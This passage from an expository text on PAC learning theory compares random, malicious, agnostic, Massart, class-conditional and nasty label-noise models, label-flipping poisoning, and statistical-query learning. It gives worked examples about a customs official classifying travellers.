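Kearns and Li remarked that their results also hold for randomised hypotheses, but the limit of ε/(1 + ε) on the noise rate does not. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes a randomised learner that tolerates slightly higher rates. Randomisation halves the floor on clean error, which was η/(1 − η). Cesa-Bianchi and his co-authors could approach the new floor only with a sample larger than the number of possible instances. With a sample of ordinary size, they got the error down to 6/7 of the old floor, and they left open whether a learner could do better.

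*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) settled the question by showing that, for a class of VC dimension d, a sample of order d/ε² is enough to come within ε of the lower floor. The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of rules from the class, and its hypothesis predicts 1 with a probability that rises with the weight of the rules that predict 1. In each round, it finds the possible target against which this hypothesis does worst on the sample and adds that rule to the collection. It tolerates more error against rules that contradict many training labels, because such a rule can be the target only if the adversary supplied all of those labels. After about 1/ε rounds, the hypothesis has acceptable error against every possible target. Each round requires finding the rule with the fewest weighted disagreements, which can be computationally hard.

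The coin matters only when a single instance is common enough to account for much of the error, as the accompanied traveller does here. Blanc shows that if every instance is rare, the learner can toss one coin per instance in advance and fix the results, which produces a deterministic hypothesis with about the same clean error. In practice, an official who met the same kind of traveller thousands of times could check the verdict by other means, so the case that forces the higher minimum error is somewhat artificial.

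### Wrong labels on genuine instances

The agnostic adversary cannot invent instances, but it can raise the clean error even more at the same noise rate. Suppose the class contains the original target and a share η of the labels are wrong, in a pattern the adversary fixed beforehand. Take two targets, f₁ and f₂, that disagree on a region of probability 2η and agree everywhere else. The adversary makes a random half of the labels in that region wrong and leaves the rest alone, so the total share of wrong labels is η. Each label in the region is then equally likely to take either value, whichever target is the true one, so the data have the same distribution under both targets.

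On each instance in the region, f₁ and f₂ give opposite labels, so any hypothesis disagrees with one of them. Its clean errors against the two targets therefore add up to at least 2η, and at least one is η or more. Randomizing the predictions does not help, because the chances of contradicting f₁ and f₂ on each instance still add up to one. So every learner has a clean error of at least η for one of the targets, however much data and computing time it has.

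Deterministic hypotheses can do worse if the region consists of a single common instance. Any fixed answer there is wrong for one of the targets, and the clean error is then 2η. Blanc credits this argument to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002).

With enough data, minimising disagreements with the noisy labels gives a clean error of at most 2η + ε. The target has a noisy error of η, so the chosen rule has a noisy error of at most η + ε. Its clean error can exceed its noisy error by at most the share of wrong labels, which is also η.

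The threshold rules on the numbers from 0 to 10 show that this bound is nearly exact, even when every instance is rare. With the target's threshold at 5 and a fifth of the labels wrong, labelling every number from 6 up to 8 as 0 gave the learner a clean error of 0.3. A more effective adversary spreads the same share of errors over the numbers from 5 up to 8.8, making each label there wrong with probability 0.526, so that wrong labels slightly outnumber correct ones on that stretch. A threshold of 8.8 then has a noisy error of 0.18, against 0.20 for the target. More data make the outcome worse in this case, because a learner that might still choose a threshold near 5 on a small sample will almost certainly choose one near 8.8 on a large sample, with a clean error of about 0.38.

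Blanc proves that randomised hypotheses let a learner guarantee a clean error of η + ε, rather than about 2η, with a sample of order d/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. A guarantee of 1.01η + ε needs only about d/ε examples. The method is similar to the one for malicious noise, but no single algorithm is optimal for both kinds of noise. With deterministic hypotheses, minimising disagreements is optimal for both.

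Wrong labels do more harm than wholly invented examples because each wrong label also takes away a correct one. The agnostic adversary can choose to mislabel accompanied travellers in particular, so errors at rate η can produce as many wrong labels as correct ones in a region of probability 2η. The malicious adversary cannot single out honest examples of accompanied travellers for removal, so it has to outnumber them with invented ones. At η = 0.05, the minimum error for deterministic hypotheses is 10% under agnostic noise and 5.3% under malicious noise.

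### Why the agnostic goal is OPT plus ε

Agnostic learning requires a noisy error of at most OPT + ε, which a learner can always achieve with enough data when the VC dimension is finite. A definition that required an arbitrarily small clean error would be useless because no learner could meet it. In the example of f₁ and f₂, both targets have a noisy error of η, the lowest possible, so the learner can output either one without knowing which the adversary started from.

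Minimising disagreements meets this goal, although the search can take a very long time. Blanc points out that the literature uses both measures of success, and the choice between them affects whether this method looks optimal. It is optimal when error is measured against the noisy labels, but its clean error, measured against the original target, can be twice that of the best randomised method. Under RCN the choice of measure matters less, because the two errors rank all hypotheses in the same order.

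The weaker goal makes sense when the learner needs to predict the labels themselves, including the wrong ones. For example, the noisy error is the right measure if customs wants to forecast which travellers its inspectors will arrest. But a noisy error close to OPT guarantees little about how well the learner identifies actual smugglers, unless the share of wrong labels is small.

### Learning when errors are rare enough

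Malicious noise is much less of an obstacle when its rate η is well below ε. Kearns and Li proved that when η is below ε/4, the learner can accept any hypothesis that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of a large enough sample.

The target contradicts only examples that the adversary supplied, so on average it contradicts less than ε/4 of the sample. A hypothesis with a clean error of ε or more contradicts at least ε of the honest examples. Even if it agrees with everything from the adversary, it contradicts at least ε(1 − η) of the total, which is more than 3ε/4. The cut-off at ε/2 lies between the two, and

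m ≥ (24/ε)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))

examples are enough to keep the observed rates on the correct sides of it. For the official's million rules about the number of warning signs, with ε = δ = 0.05, this gives about 8,400 examples and covers malicious rates up to 1.25%. The number grows as 1/ε, as it does without noise.

For these rules, the majority label for each number of signs again gives a suitable hypothesis. Uncorrupted examples with the same number of signs all have the same label, so for each number, at least one of the two labels comes only from the adversary. This hypothesis therefore contradicts no more examples than the adversary supplied. Kearns and Li showed that the algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rates up to ε/8, which is within a constant factor of the absolute limit.

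It matters that the official sees both smugglers and innocent travellers. The shortcut for conjunctions uses only positive examples, and Kearns and Li proved that any such algorithm for n attributes can tolerate a malicious rate of at most ε/(n − 1), which is 0.26% for 20 attributes and ε = 0.05. Their proof uses n possible targets, each requiring a single attribute. The honest examples include travellers who lack one of the other attributes, at the same low rate for each. The adversary adds travellers who lack the required attribute at that rate too, so every attribute is missing equally often and the learner cannot tell which one the target requires.

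The same limit applies to random flips. If every innocent traveller lacks only the required attribute, then innocent travellers mislabelled as smugglers are the same examples that the adversary would have supplied. A learner can therefore easily tolerate high rates of random noise only if it can compare examples with both labels.

### Turning any efficient learner into a tolerant one

Many classes have an efficient algorithm for clean data but no known efficient way to find a nearly consistent hypothesis when some data are wrong. Kearns and Li found a general conversion for such algorithms. Let s be the number of examples that the algorithm needs to reach a clean error of ε/8 with probability one half. The conversion tolerates malicious noise at a rate of about

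ln(s)/s,

provided that this is no more than about ε/8.

The method relies on the chance that a small sample contains no errors. At this noise rate, s examples in a row are all error-free with probability close to 1/s, and at least 1/s². The learner runs the algorithm many times, each time on a new sample, until at least one run has very probably used clean data and succeeded. To find a successful hypothesis, it tests all the results on another noisy sample and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. The noise rate is low enough for this test to eliminate the bad hypotheses.

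For conjunctions over 20 attributes with ε = 0.1, the sample size s is about 1,800 and the tolerable error rate is 0.41%. At that rate, about one sample in 1,800 is free of errors, and half of the runs on clean samples succeed. For 95% confidence the learner needs about 15,000 runs, which use 27 million examples before the final test. The number of examples is polynomial, so the method counts as efficient in theory, but it is large for such a low error rate.

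The absolute limit for ε = 0.1 is 9.1%, more than twenty times higher. For conjunctions over n attributes, the conversion tolerates a rate of order (ε/n) ln(n/ε), which shrinks as n grows, while the absolute limit stays the same. Kearns and Li narrowed the gap for targets with few conditions, with an algorithm whose tolerance depends mainly on the number of conditions. They also gave evidence that the gap is hard to close completely. An efficient learner that outputs conjunctions and comes close to the absolute limit would yield a better approximation algorithm for set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. At the time, no known efficient algorithm for set cover had a better guarantee than a simple greedy one.

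### The cost of approaching the limit

Even with unlimited computing time, a learner needs more and more data as the malicious rate approaches ε/(1 + ε). Write Δ for the distance that remains, so that η = ε/(1 + ε) − Δ. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, proved that a learner with deterministic hypotheses needs at least the order of

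d/Δ + ε/Δ²

examples, up to logarithmic factors.

The term ε/Δ² appears in the example with two kinds of traveller. When the noise rate is below the limit, accompanied travellers carry the correct label more often than the wrong one, by a margin of (1 + ε)Δ as a share of all examples. In a sample of size m, the correct label's expected lead is therefore about mΔ. Accompanied travellers make up roughly 2ε of the sample, so the random variation in this lead is of order √(mε). The lead exceeds the variation once m reaches about ε/Δ². The same reasoning gives the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² under RCN, except that here the evidence vanishes near η = ε instead of near one half.

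For the official's class, d is 20. With ε = 0.05 and constants and logarithms ignored, the bound gives:

| Malicious noise rate | Δ | d/Δ | ε/Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.76% | 0.01 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 4.66% | 0.001 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 4.75% | 0.0001 | 200,000 | 5 million |

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that randomised hypotheses avoid this growth in sample size near ε/(1 + ε), and that about d/ε examples are then enough to tolerate noise rates slightly above that value. The growth reappears near 2ε/(1 + 2ε), where the learner needs a sample of order dε/Δ², with Δ now the distance to this higher limit. They also found that, under malicious noise, minimising disagreements can require far more examples than another algorithm with deterministic hypotheses, as it does for unions of d intervals on a line.

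The table compares the three models for a target in the class and an arbitrary distribution of instances. The limits do not take computing time into account. For agnostic noise, η is the share of wrong labels.

| | Random classification noise | Malicious noise | Agnostic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise rates that allow a clean error of ε | Any rate below 1/2 | Below ε/(1 + ε), or 2ε/(1 + 2ε) with randomised hypotheses | Below ε/2, or ε with randomised hypotheses |
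| Floor on clean error at rate η | None | η/(1 − η), or half of that with randomised hypotheses | 2η, or η with randomised hypotheses |
| The floor at η = 0.05 | None | 5.3%, or 2.6% | 10%, or 5% |
| What more data buys | A clean error ever closer to zero | A clean error closer to the floor | A noisy error closer to OPT, while the clean error may stay as high as 2η |

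## Choosing the label and choosing the victim

Unlike a random coin, the malicious and agnostic adversaries know the target, can choose not to corrupt an example, and can concentrate on the instances that matter most. The malicious adversary can also invent examples. Adding these powers to random flips one at a time shows which of them makes learning harder.

### An adversary who may decline to flip

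Under malicious classification noise, the source draws x from D and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability η < 1/2. On tails, it returns x with the correct label. On heads, an adversary who knows the target chooses the label but cannot alter x. Each choice may depend on earlier examples, so the examples need not be independent.

Robert Sloan showed in *Four Types of Noise in Data for PAC Learning* (1995) that this adversary does not increase the number of examples a learner needs. If the class is finite and contains the target, and the learner knows an upper bound η_b on η, then minimising disagreements still succeeds with the sample size from Angluin and Laird's theorem for random flips, calculated with η_b.

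The proof, which Diochnos sets out in full, compares two samples with the same instances and the same coin tosses. In the first, every toss of heads flips a label, as under RCN. The adversary produces the second, which differs from the first only where the adversary chose not to flip a label. Restoring those labels one at a time turns the first sample into the second.

Let the lead of the target f over a bad rule h be the number of labels that h contradicts minus the number that f contradicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first sample gives f a positive lead over every bad rule. Restoring the flipped label of an instance x never reduces the lead. If h and f agree on x, both contradict the flipped label and neither contradicts the restored one, so the lead stays the same. If they disagree on x, only f contradicts the flipped label and only h contradicts the restored one, so the lead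 rises by two. Therefore, if f has a positive lead over every bad rule in the first sample, it still does after any flipped labels are restored.

The ten draws from the threshold example illustrate this. The coin landed heads on 9.0 and 2.2. If both labels are flipped, a threshold of 9.5 contradicts five labels and the target contradicts two, so the target leads by three. If the adversary leaves only the label of 9.0 alone, the counts become six and one, and the lead rises to five. If it leaves only the label of 2.2 alone, the counts become four and one, and the lead is still three.

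The target's lead does not shrink even if the adversary sees the whole sample and every coin toss before deciding which labels to restore. The argument also holds for any sample size, so the better bound for RCN, which grows as 1/ε, carries over. An adversary who wants a bad rule to overtake the target can do no better than flip every label it is allowed to, as RCN already does. Diochnos remarks on the resulting "naming paradox", in which the "malicious" source generally produces fewer wrong labels than the random one at the same rate η.

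The adversary can still mislead the learner about the noise rate. Suppose travellers with exactly ten warning signs make up just over 5% of the total. The adversary flips each of their labels with the maximum allowed probability, η = 0.45, and leaves all other labels alone. The target's noisy error is then only about 0.023, so Angluin and Laird's procedure for bounding η would stop in its first round with η_b = 1/4. For the official's class, with ε = δ = 0.05, the 1/ε bound then requires about 2,700 examples, about 135 of which are travellers with ten signs. Wrong labels equal or outnumber correct ones in that group about 12% of the time, which exceeds the 5% chance of failure the official accepted. Under this kind of noise, the learner needs a valid bound on η from another source.

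### When the chance of a flip depends on the instance

Under Massart noise, each instance x has its own flip probability η(x), which the learner does not know and which can take any value up to a bound η < 1/2. The flips are independent, as under RCN, but some instances can be harder to label than others.

To compare a hypothesis h with the target, consider a single instance. If h and f agree on it, they contradict its label equally often. If they disagree, h contradicts the label with probability 1 − η(x) and f with probability η(x), a difference of 1 − 2η(x). Averaging over all instances gives

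noisy error of h − noisy error of f = E[(1 − 2η(x)) · 1(h(x) ≠ f(x))],

where the last factor is 1 if h and f disagree on x and 0 otherwise. When η(x) is the same everywhere, the right-hand side becomes (1 − 2η) times the clean error of h, which is the equation for RCN. Under Massart noise, 1 − 2η(x) is never less than 1 − 2η, so the gap between h and f is at least as large as it would be if every label had the maximum flip rate. The target therefore still has the lowest noisy error.

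However, the order of the other rules can change because a mistake on an instance whose label is rarely flipped adds more to the noisy error than a mistake on one whose label is often flipped. Suppose 10% of travellers carry bulky luggage, their inspections give the wrong verdict 40% of the time, and all other inspections are correct. Rule A is wrong about everyone with bulky luggage. Rule B is wrong about 5% of travellers, none of whom carry bulky luggage.

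| Rule | Clean error | Noisy error under RCN, η = 0.4 | Noisy error under this Massart noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The swap between A and B does no harm if the class also contains the target, but with only A and B to choose from, minimising disagreements picks A, the worse rule, however much data there is. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization*, proved that when the flip rate varies, minimising disagreements still finds the best rule if that rule has a clean error of zero. They also gave a counterexample with linear classifiers where the best rule's clean error is above zero.

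The formula also limits how much accuracy is lost by choosing the rule with the lowest noisy error. Any rule's noisy error exceeds the target's by at least 1 − 2η times the rule's clean error and at most the clean error itself. The chosen rule's clean error is therefore at most 1/(1 − 2η) times the lowest in the class. At η = 0.4 this factor is 5, so Massart noise can be considerably worse than RCN when no rule in the class has low clean error.

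### Massart noise as an adversary with a narrow view

Massart noise is malicious classification noise with an adversary who looks only at the current instance. To produce a flip rate of 0.1 when η is 0.4, the adversary flips a quarter of the labels it gets to control. In general, it flips each of those labels with probability η(x)/η. Conversely, any adversary who decides from the instance alone, even at random, produces some flip rate η(x). *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) credits this observation to Sloan's 1988 work and describes Massart noise as an "oblivious" adversary who controls a randomly selected share η of the labels.

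The names in the literature do not follow this distinction consistently. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) traces the model to Sloan and Ronald Rivest, who called it "malicious misclassification noise" in the 1980s, and to a very similar 1982 definition by Vladimir Vapnik. In 2006, Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec formulated the version named after Massart. *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models* (Jabbari, Holte and Zilles, 2012) also describes malicious classification noise as a model in which flip rates vary by instance, whereas Diochnos lets the adversary react to earlier examples as well. The difference does not affect the number of examples needed, because Sloan's theorem covers the adversary that can react to earlier examples.

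So Massart noise needs no more data than RCN at the maximum rate, provided that the target is in the class. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that one might even expect Massart noise to be easier than RCN, since the flip rate can only go down. The same guarantee does not extend to computing time, because many efficient algorithms rely on a uniform flip rate.

The original definition also allows η(x) to equal one half. The labels of such instances carry no information, so no learner can guarantee a low clean error on them. A learner can still reach a noisy error of OPT + ε, where OPT is the average of η(x). For a class of VC dimension d, Diakonikolas and Kane cite a bound of order d/ε² examples to do so.

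Tsybakov noise lies in between, with flip rates that may come arbitrarily close to one half as long as few instances have such rates. Suppose that for every t, at most a share 2t of instances have a rate within t of one half, so at most 10% have a rate of 0.45 or more. A rule with clean error e has the lowest noisy error when its mistakes fall on the noisiest instances. By the formula above, its noisy error then exceeds the target's by at least e²/2. For e = 0.05 that is 0.00125, a quarter of the gap under RCN at η = 0.45. The target still has the lowest noisy error, but the minimum gap now shrinks with the square of the clean error, so high accuracy takes more data.

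### When the chance of a flip depends on the true label

Class-conditional noise has two flip rates, η₊ for instances whose correct label is 1 and η₋ for those whose correct label is 0. If both are below one half, this is a special case of Massart noise. The usual assumption is only that η₊ + η₋ is less than one, so one of the rates may exceed one half. Diochnos gives pseudo-labels as an example, which are labels that an earlier model assigns to unlabelled data. If that model is biased, it may be wrong about most instances in some part of the data.

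Suppose inspections miss 60% of smugglers and lead to the arrest of 10% of innocent travellers. The noise rate for smugglers, η₊, is then 0.6, so 1 − 2η₊ is −0.2, and classifying a smuggler as innocent lowers the noisy error. The rule that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels therefore classifies every traveller as innocent.

The data still distinguish the two groups, because 40% of smugglers carry the label "smuggler" and only 10% of innocent travellers do. The learner's mistake is to look for a majority when it should use a cut-off between 10% and 40%. It can do this by giving unequal weights to the disagreements. Let θ be the midpoint of the two shares, (1 − η₊ + η₋)/2, which is 0.25 here. If the learner gives weight 1 − θ to each "smuggler" label that a rule contradicts and θ to each "innocent" label, a ratio of three to one, then

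weighted noisy error of h = a constant + ½(1 − η₊ − η₋) × clean error of h.

This is a straight line again, so the weights restore the order of all the rules, whether or not the class contains the target. Here 1 − η₊ − η₋ replaces 1 − 2η, which explains the condition on the sum. To choose the weights, however, the learner must know or estimate the difference between the two rates.

Knowing the flip rates can also help a learner more generally. In Angluin and Laird's example with two instances, minimising disagreements fails because the rarer instance has a flip rate above one half. For such cases, Jabbari and colleagues propose that the learner use the known rates to work out what labels each rule would produce after the noise, then choose the rule whose noisy labels best match the data. In the example, this in effect reverses the labels of the rarer instance. They prove that, for a finite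 set of instances, learning is possible whenever no flip rate is exactly one half and the instance alone determines whether its rate is above or below one half.

### Choosing whose label to flip

In all the models so far, chance determines which labels can be corrupted. Diochnos uses this to distinguish noise from poisoning. In a poisoning attack, the adversary can corrupt up to a set share of the sample and chooses which examples to corrupt. He shows how this can harm a learner that minimises disagreements, even if the adversary can change only labels.

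His example uses symmetric Boolean functions, like the official's rules about the number of warning signs. Suppose that each of the 19 signs is present with probability one half, independently of the others. Then 5.2% of travellers have exactly six signs. Since the official adopts the majority label in each group, the adversary only needs to flip slightly more than half of the labels in the six-sign group, or about 2.6% of all labels. The resulting rule is wrong about everyone with six signs, so its clean error is 5.2%. If the official's target is ε = 0.05, flipping slightly more than ε/2 of all labels is enough to make the official miss it.

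More data make the attack more reliable. In a sample of 10,000, about 518 travellers have six signs, with a standard deviation of 22. A budget of 3% allows 300 flips, enough to make the wrong label the majority in a group of up to 599. In a small sample, the group might by chance be too large for the budget.

This example relied on one group making up just over 5% of travellers. In Diochnos's general version, the adversary collects groups until their combined share reaches ε, and flips a narrow majority in each. The last group may push the total past ε, so the groups need to be small. A budget of ε/2 + ξ is enough if every group has a share below 2ξ. The largest group's share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of signs n grows. With ε = 0.05 and a budget of 3%, about 6,400 signs are enough to guarantee success without relying on a group of a convenient size.

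Malicious classification noise at a rate of 3% would be harmless in the same situation, because the coin would let the adversary corrupt only about 16 of the 518 labels, and the adversary would need about 260. Even at a rate of 45%, the adversary would control on average only 45% of the labels in any group. The coin spreads the opportunities for corruption evenly, so given enough data, correct labels remain the majority in every group.

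The attack does not require seeing the sample in advance. By corrupting about 2.6% of all labels, an agnostic adversary could decide beforehand to make 51% of the labels wrong among travellers with six signs, and do the same damage in a large enough sample. That is why the attack starts to work at a noise rate of ε/2, the same rate at which agnostic noise defeats every learner with deterministic hypotheses.

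### Nasty noise

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*. The source first draws a complete clean sample. The adversary sees all of it, chooses which examples to corrupt, and replaces each with any instance and any label. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* requires the number of corrupted examples to have the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η. The adversary may make this number depend on the sample, as long as its overall distribution is correct. Other authors cap the number at a fixed share of the sample.

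*Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) explains that the nasty noise model generalises both malicious and agnostic noise. The nasty adversary can remove good examples of its choice, which the malicious adversary cannot do, and it can change instances as well as labels, while the agnostic adversary can change only labels.

With deterministic hypotheses and unlimited computing time, the lowest clean error that a learner can guarantee under nasty noise is 2η, the same as under agnostic noise, so the adversary's power to invent instances makes no difference. It does raise the error for randomised hypotheses. Blanc proves that the lowest achievable error is 3η/2 for nasty noise, compared with η for agnostic noise and about η/2 for malicious noise. The upper bound comes from applying his algorithm for malicious noise to the nasty sample. Its mistakes on the surviving clean examples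 amount to at most about η/2 of the sample, and at worst it is also wrong about all the examples that the adversary removed, which adds η. At η = 0.05, the lowest achievable error under nasty noise is 7.5% with randomised hypotheses and 10% with deterministic ones.

All these minimum errors are within a constant factor of η, so nasty noise is not drastically worse than malicious noise for a learner with unlimited time. Guy Blanc, Yizhi Huang, Tal Malkin and Rocco Servedio asked whether the same is true for efficient algorithms. They found that it depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution of instances.

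### When the learner must handle every distribution

In the distribution-free setting, Blanc, Huang, Malkin and Servedio prove that any class that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate. If the original algorithm has a clean error of at most ε, the new one has a clean error of at most

1.01 × (ε(1 − η) + η).

With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.06, this is 10.8%. The lowest ε achievable under malicious noise with deterministic hypotheses is η/(1 − η). At that value, the expression in brackets equals 2η, which is the corresponding limit for nasty noise.

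Removing examples amounts to changing the distribution. Suppose the adversary deletes most of the accompanied travellers from the sample and adds fake examples. To the learner, this looks like a malicious adversary at a different airport, where few travellers have companions. A distribution-free algorithm must work at that airport too, so its hypothesis has clean error at most ε there. The two airports differ in a share η of travellers, and even if the hypothesis is wrong about all of them, its clean error at the real airport is at most ε(1 − η) + η.

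This covers an adversary who fixes the corrupted distribution in advance. To extend the result to one who sees the sample first, the proof uses a general theorem by Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant, which shows that seeing the sample gives an adversary no essential advantage. However, the conversion makes the learner less reliable. With clean data, the standard remedy is to divide the sample into parts, train a hypothesis on each, and use a final part to pick a good one. A nasty adversary sees all the parts together and can coordinate its corruptions, so the hypotheses and the final test are no longer independent. The paper shows that this remedy can fail and constructs another that works.

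Kearns and Li's general conversion turns an efficient algorithm for clean data that uses s examples into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of about ln(s)/s. The equivalence yields a similar result for nasty noise. Previously, the obvious method tolerated nasty noise only at rates well below 1/s, where a sample of size s probably contains no errors.

### When the distribution is fixed

The equivalence fails if the algorithm has to work for only one distribution, such as the uniform distribution. For any factor r, the same paper constructs a class that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

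Each rule in the class labels one part of the instances with the bits of a long codeword, repeating each bit many times. It labels the rest with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs an efficient algorithm without the key can't distinguish from coin tosses. The key depends on the codeword, so a learner has to recover the codeword to predict the pseudorandom labels.

A malicious adversary can only add oppositely labeled copies of the honest examples that reveal a bit, because it cannot delete the originals. The learner then sees the same instance with both labels, detects the interference, and treats the bit as unknown. Even with many bits unknown, the code leaves only a short list of possible codewords, which the learner tests on the other instances.

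A nasty adversary can replace a 1 with a 0 without leaving a contradiction. The codewords contain so few 1s that the adversary can change them all within its noise rate, and the learner then sees only 0s whatever the codeword was. The construction needs a fixed distribution, because a distribution that left out the codeword instances would make the class impossible to learn efficiently even from clean data.

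Here too, the paper shows that a malicious adversary who sees the whole sample before choosing its fakes is essentially equivalent to the standard one, as long as chance still decides which examples it may replace. The extra harm comes from letting the adversary choose which examples to remove.

For many algorithms the gap is much smaller. Blanc, Huang, Malkin and Servedio consider algorithms whose output stays the same when a contradictory pair, the same instance once with each label, is added to the sample. Minimising disagreements has this property, apart from how it breaks ties, because every rule contradicts exactly one label of such a pair. Against these algorithms, a malicious adversary can in effect delete an honest example by adding its contradiction. Replacing an honest example with a fake one therefore takes two corruptions, one to cancel the honest example and one to add the fake,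 while a nasty adversary needs only one. An efficient algorithm of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be turned into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The factor of two is the best possible, again if one-way functions exist.

The class with the arbitrarily large gap is artificial, since its rules were designed to hide a codeword. It is an open question whether any natural class has a similar gap, or even whether paying attention to contradictions helps a learner on any natural class.

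## Statistical queries: learning from averages

Under random classification noise, a learner can succeed with a moderate number of examples by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, but finding that rule can take far too long. Efficient algorithms that tolerate this noise therefore usually compute averages over a large sample and correct them for the noise, instead of searching for that rule.

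### Why the search is hard

Angluin and Laird proved that minimising disagreements is NP-hard even for monotone conjunctions, which can require attributes but cannot forbid them. This means no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof, which Diochnos gives in full, translates vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a set of labelled examples.

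Suppose a city wants to post as few guards as possible at street corners so that every street has a guard on at least one end. Let n be the number of corners, and describe each traveller by n attributes, one per corner. For each corner, create one traveller who lacks only that corner's attribute, labelled "smuggler". For each street, create n + 1 identical travellers who lack only the attributes of its two ends, labelled "innocent".

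Each attribute a conjunction requires corresponds to a guard at one corner. The conjunction contradicts one "smuggler" label for each attribute it requires and all n + 1 "innocent" labels of each street without a guard. Requiring every attribute contradicts only n labels, so the conjunction with the fewest disagreements gives the smallest set of guards that covers every street.

Four corners and streets 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and 3–4 give 24 examples. Requiring attributes 1 and 3 contradicts two labels, and guards at corners 1 and 3 cover every street. Requiring only attribute 1 contradicts six labels, because street 3–4 has no guard.

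Independent flips would almost never produce labels like these, so the proof does not show that conjunctions are hard to learn under RCN. As Diochnos stresses, a class may still be easy to learn by some method other than minimising disagreements. In agnostic learning, however, the distribution P could be uniform over these 24 examples. A learner required to output a conjunction with noisy error very close to OPT would then have to solve the guard problem. Diochnos notes that agnostic learning of conjunctions remains NP-hard even if the learner may output any halfspace.

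### Replacing examples with averages

A single wrong label can ruin the deletion shortcut for conjunctions, but it barely changes an average over thousands of examples. Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* builds a model of learning on this difference.

In the statistical query model, the learner never sees an individual example. It chooses a function q(x, y) of an instance and its label, along with a tolerance τ, and receives a number v that satisfies

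|v − E[q(x, f(x))]| ≤ τ, with x drawn from D.

For instance, if q is 1 for a smuggler who travels alone and 0 for everyone else, the answer is the share of travellers who are solitary smugglers, to within τ. A query can also estimate the clean error of a hypothesis h, with q equal to 1 when h(x) differs from y and 0 otherwise. Kearns's queries take only the values 0 and 1, but later work allows any value from −1 to 1.

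The answer may be any number within τ of the true average, so the algorithm has to succeed even if every answer is wrong by τ in the most harmful direction. The definition has no confidence parameter δ, because the answers never fall outside the tolerance.

For an algorithm to be efficient, its running time, the time needed to compute each q, and 1/τ must grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem and 1/ε. The condition on 1/τ prevents the learner from requesting averages too precise to estimate from a sample of reasonable size. A learner that has clean examples can therefore answer each query itself by averaging q over a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2 ln(2/δ)/τ² examples are enough to answer one query with values between −1 and 1 to within τ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

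### Correcting an average for random flips

Under RCN, averaging q over the sample gives the wrong answer, but the learner can correct it. The correction is simplest with labels of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Balcan and Feldman (2013), in *Statistical Active Learning Algorithms for Noise Tolerance and Differential Privacy*, derive it by splitting the query into a part that ignores the label and a part that the label multiplies:

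q(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)·y,

where a(x) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] and b(x) = ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)].

Flips cannot affect the average of a(x). In the other part, the noisy label y equals f(x) with probability 1 − η and −f(x) with probability η, so for any given instance its average value is (1 − 2η)f(x). The noise therefore shrinks the average of b(x)·y by the factor 1 − 2η, whatever the function b is. Dividing by this factor undoes the damage:

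E[q(x, f(x))] = E[a(x)] + E[b(x)·y] / (1 − 2η).

Suppose 40% of travellers are alone and a quarter of those are smugglers, so 10% of all travellers are solitary smugglers. At η = 0.2, inspectors label 14% of all travellers as solitary smugglers, made up of 8% who are smugglers and 6% who are innocent. For this query, a and b are both ½ for solitary travellers and 0 for everyone else. The average of a(x) is 0.2, and the average of b(x)·y is ½ × (0.14 − 0.26), or −0.06. Dividing −0.06 by 0.6 gives −0.1, and adding 0.2 gives 0.1, the correct answer.

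The division also magnifies sampling error. To keep the final answer within τ, the learner can estimate the average of a(x) to within τ/2 and the average of b(x)·y to within (1 − 2η)τ/2. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a sufficient sample size of

m ≥ 8 ln(4/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2η)²).

For τ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this is about 243,000 examples at η = 0.2 and 8.8 million at η = 0.45. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is the same as for minimising disagreements, and no method can avoid it.

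An algorithm usually makes many queries, and later ones may depend on earlier answers. The learner can draw a new sample for each query. Kearns showed that it can also use one sample for all of them if that sample is large enough to give accurate answers to every query the algorithm might make. For a finite set of possible queries, the size of this shared sample grows only with the logarithm of their number.

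Kearns's theorem follows: any class that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently under RCN at any noise rate below one half. The theorem holds however the statistical query algorithm uses the answers, and even if the algorithm works only for one particular distribution of instances.

Kearns's original proof divided the instances by whether the label affects the value of q. *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries* (Aslam and Decatur, 1994) gives a shorter derivation that also covers queries with values other than 0 and 1. This derivation combines the average of q on the noisy sample with its average on the same sample with every label reversed.

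### Guessing the noise rate

The correction requires a value for η, and a poor guess can distort the answer badly. In the example with solitary smugglers, where η is 0.2 and the correct answer is 10%, a guess of 0.3 would give 5% and a guess of 0.1 would give 12.5%.

A learner that knows only an upper bound η_b on the noise rate can run the algorithm once for each of several guesses at the rate and keep the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest fresh noisy examples. The runs can share one sample because the averages of a(x) and b(x)·y do not depend on the guess.

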